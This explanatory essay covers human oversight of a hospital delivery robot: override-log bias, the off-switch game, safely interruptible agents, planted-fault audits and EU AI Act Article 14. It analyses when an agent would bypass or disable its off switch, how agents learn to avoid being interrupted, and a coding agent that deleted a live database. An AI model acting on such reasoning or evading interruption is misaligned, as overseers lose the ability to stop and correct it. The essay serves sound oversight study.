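At 30 deliveries a day, the robot needs 100 days to make 3,000 trips. The engineer can instead replay recorded situations through the new policy overnight, but this shows only which route the robot would choose, not what would happen along it. Replaying one afternoon 150 times doesn't count as 150 trials, because every run has the same corridor and visitors.

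Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, each with its own sample size. If only 60 of the robot's 3,000 trips went through dim, busy corridors, the limit for those corridors is 5%, regardless of the total number of trips. The article also warns that treating the limit as an estimate can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

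*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the hospital's reviewers notice only half of the wrong decisions, the limit after 150 apparently faultless trips is 4%, not 2%.

Repeated repair attempts also weaken the test. A robot that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 150 trials without an error. If the engineer tries ten repairs that each leave this error rate, and keeps whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. She therefore needs fresh cases for the final test. She also needs a different kind of explanation from the one used in training, in case the repair changed only the explanation.

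### How corrections distort the record

Overrides come only from trips that somebody chose to watch. If a robot makes 1,000 trips, 200 of them at mealtimes, it might choose wrongly on 20 mealtime trips and 40 others. The operator watches every mealtime trip and one in twenty of the rest. Even if she catches every error on the trips she watches, her log will contain 20 mealtime errors and about two others. Mealtime trips will seem to account for about 91% of the errors, when they account for a third.

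Random audits correct this. If a computer picks one trip in twenty at random, each error found in that sample represents 20, and the estimate becomes 20 + 2 × 20 = 60, which is right. The estimate is rough, because the sample could easily have contained no errors or four. If the operator instead picks trips that look odd, multiplying by 20 will exaggerate the problem.

The next distortion is worse because a good operator causes it. When she sends the robot down route B, nobody finds out what would have happened on route A. Suppose half of the mealtimes are busy, with an average of 1.2 collisions per run on A, and half are quiet, with an average of 0.4. The true mealtime average is then 0.8, as before. If she overrides the robot whenever the corridor is busy, it completes only the quiet runs on A, which average 0.4. An engineer who retrains the robot on completed trips will wrongly conclude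 that its original forecast was correct.

Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data therefore biases it, as Orseau and Armstrong also warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Where the worst outcome of a disputed decision is a delay, the hospital could correct for this by letting a random tenth of such decisions run as the robot chose and counting each result ten times. It shouldn't do this where somebody could get hurt, but it can count trolleys with a camera in the corridor, which answers much of the question at no risk.

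The log also reflects the preferences of whoever does the overriding. If one operator works every lunch shift, the robot's lunchtime weights will gradually come to match hers. To measure this effect, the engineer can have several reviewers judge the same sample of cases independently, fit the weights to some reviewers' choices, and check whether those weights predict the others' choices. If they don't, more data from the same operator won't help.

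### Whose values the robot learns

Imagine that three operators agree on everything except how many minutes a collision is worth.

| Operator | Collision weight | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| Porter | 5 | A |
| Nurse | 12 | B |
| Safety officer | 60 | C |

The average of their weights is about 26, which selects route B. But one person can shift the average by exaggerating. If the safety officer claims that a collision is worth 200 minutes, the average rises to about 72 and the robot takes route C. The median is 12 in both cases, so he gains nothing by overstating his view. However, the median also doesn't reflect how strongly he feels, which may matter if he is the only one who has read the injury reports.

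The porter, the safety officer and the patients all have interests in how the robot behaves. The porter has to walk to the robot when it gets stuck, and the safety officer has to explain collisions but not late medicines. The patients whose rooms the robot enters have no override button, so a system that learns only from overrides will get no feedback from them.

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues shows how bias can enter the data this way. The judges whose overrides did harm reported giving far more weight to factors such as race than the others did. They made up about 90% of the judges and overrode the algorithm as often as the rest, so if a system had been trained on all the overrides, about nine in ten of its examples would have come from them. A majority vote among the judges wouldn't have helped, because using several reviewers cancels out one person's quirks but not a bias that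 most of them share.

Before retraining, it helps to find out what a disagreement is about. When two operators disagree about route A at lunchtime, the hospital can ask each how many collisions they expect and how many minutes they would give up to avoid one.

- If they differ on the number of collisions, the accident log can settle it, and neither of them needs to compromise.
- If they differ on the minutes, no log can settle it. Someone with the authority to decide has to choose a weight or a fixed limit, preferably after asking patients, and record the reason.
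- If one of them was thinking of stretchers, the robot lacks an objective.

In the meantime, the engineer can train the system on corrections that agree with everyone's weights. The disputed ones should wait, because once they are mixed into the training data, it is hard to tell whose view prevailed.

### Why an agent might accept being stopped

An agent that learns from experience also learns from being interrupted, and it may learn to prevent it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when an agent would have a reason not to. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know for certain. It has three options:

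- act at once, in a way that leaves the person no chance to stop it, which is worth U;
- announce the action and wait while the person allows it or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the delivery robot could cut through a ward's day room, which is worth 4 if the ward doesn't mind and −6 if it does. If the robot is 70% sure that the ward doesn't mind, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. If it waits for an operator who always decides correctly, the operator will stop it whenever the ward minds. Stopping is worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The robot therefore gains 1.8 on average by leaving the switch alone.

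| Average value | Robot 70% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Waits, operator never wrong | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Waits, operator wrong 10% of the time | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Waits, operator wrong 20% of the time | 1.9 | 3.0 |

A robot gains less from waiting for the operator the more often she is wrong. The less certain robot does better by waiting if she is wrong less than 39% of the time. For the more certain robot, the limit is about 7%, so even an ordinary, fairly careful operator would give it a reason to bypass her.

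Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

where π(U) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how quickly this chance rises as the action gets better. C is the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning. The first is what it gains because she does not press it at random. If her decisions had nothing to do with U, π′ would be zero and waiting could never bring a gain. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

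A designer can't secure deference simply by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

The result assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person's preferences and that the person acts on them at least roughly. It also assumes that the game has only one round, that the robot loses nothing by waiting, and that her decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

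The current delivery robot doesn't meet the first of these assumptions. It treats its learned weights as certainly correct, and an agent that is certain of its objective has a reason to defer to a person only if that person never errs. The robot stops for the operator because the engineers built it to, which is fine as long as it can't bypass her.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong worry that interrupting a robot can change what it learns to do. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Fetching a box from outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that.

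Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and not as an event in its surroundings. Whether the interruption then biases learning depends on the update rule. After each step, the agent moves its value for that step towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount, s′ the new situation and a′ the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best next action even if someone prevented the agent from taking it, whereas Sarsa uses a′ even if someone forced the agent to take it.

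Suppose that entering the corridor on route A gives a reward of −2, and the rest of the trip gives −12, or −17 if the operator turns the robot back. She does so half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values route A at −14. Sarsa values it at −2 − 14.5 = −16.5, which is worse than route B's −15, so the robot starts avoiding the corridor where she can stop it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change to the update after an interruption, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

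Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa eventually behave as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action. The stop button must also fail sometimes during learning so that the agent explores enough. Under one schedule that meets these conditions, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Other settings make it more reliable from the start, but then the agent explores less. No hospital would accept a stop button that sometimes fails around patients, so the learning would have to happen in simulation or with staff who know the risk. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the guarantee extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, which include much of the reinforcement learning behind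 language-model agents.

The most important assumption in "Safely Interruptible Agents" is that the reward function is already correct. If it is, an interruption contains no information about the task, and the agent should learn nothing from it. In the off-switch game, an interruption is valuable because the agent can learn something from it about what people want. A Q-learning robot that ignored interruptions and had the wrong collision weight would keep choosing route A, however often the operator turned it back. The hospital can still use both ideas if it applies them separately. The robot can update its forecasts with a rule that ignores interruptions, while the engineer uses the overrides and the reasons for them to revise the weights.

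Orseau and Armstrong expect that planned interruptions will need a separate solution. If the robot has to recharge at two every morning, for example, it should take this into account and not set out with a delivery at 1:58.

### When faults become rare

At 30 trips a day, a robot that chooses wrongly 5% of the time gives the operator about ten errors a week to practise on. At 2% she sees about four a week, and at 0.1% roughly one a month. As errors become rarer, her hit rate matters more for each one and is harder to measure. The small coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues can't show how far her skill and attention would decline over years of seeing so few errors.

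The hospital can measure the decline by planting faults. The engineer adds recorded trips with known errors to the trips on the operator's screen, with no real robot involved, and counts how many errors the operator catches. If she catches 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%, so it helps to pool several months of results. The exercises also give her practice. They probably overstate how many real faults she would catch, though, because people look harder when they know tests are coming, and planted faults are more frequent than real ones.

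A low hit rate can result from the job rather than the operator. For example, nobody had time to stop the coding agent that deleted a company's live database in about nine seconds. After an accident with an automated system, the nearest person often takes the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", because the person shields the system and those who built it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

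Two measurements would help settle whether the operator had a real chance to prevent the harm: the time from the first sign of trouble on her screen until the harm became unavoidable, and the time she usually takes to notice a planted fault and stop the robot. If the accident allowed her four seconds and she normally needs eight, whoever designed her task made the mistake.

Unfair blame also distorts the override data. An operator who expects to be blamed for every collision but never for a late painkiller will send the robot down route C whenever she is in doubt. A learner will infer a very high collision weight from those overrides, and the robot will become slow for reasons unrelated to the patients.

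### What the law requires

European Union law includes a version of the operator's job. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

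These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, the day most of the Act's rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

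The delivery robot is probably a special case. The Omnibus moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A route planner that trades travel time against collision risk could well fall under that exception, but its classification also depends on whether the product must be assessed by an outside body.

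Article 14 lists what an operator must be able to do. A hospital would need a record of results to know whether its operators can do these things.

| What Article 14 asks for | What a useful record would contain |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Hit rate on planted faults, for each type of fault |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Wrong decisions she approved, compared with her verdicts on the same cases before she saw the system's choice |
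| Interpret its output correctly | How well she predicts the robot's next choice, and how often she rightly answers "cannot tell" |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | False alarms, and results of overrides compared with the disputed decisions left to run |
| Stop it in a safe state | Time from first sign to standstill, the time available, failed interventions, and where the robot stopped |
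| (Article 14 has no rule on repairs) | Share of repairs that still pass the acceptance test months later |

Requiring a safe state is better than just requiring a stop button, since a robot that halts in front of a stretcher blocks its way. The Act also explicitly addresses over-reliance, which many designers forget. But nearly everything in the article concerns what the operator is *enabled* to do, so a hospital could give her a manual, a training day and a stop button and reasonably claim to comply, even if she caught only one fault in five.

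This wording is reasonable because no single hit rate would suit a delivery robot, a recruitment tool and a border camera, and the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards could supply the numbers for each type of system, and the lack of standards is one of the reasons for the delay. The article already goes further for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Even that rule sets the number of reviewers without limiting their errors. If both reviewers trust the system too much, the second confirmation adds very little.
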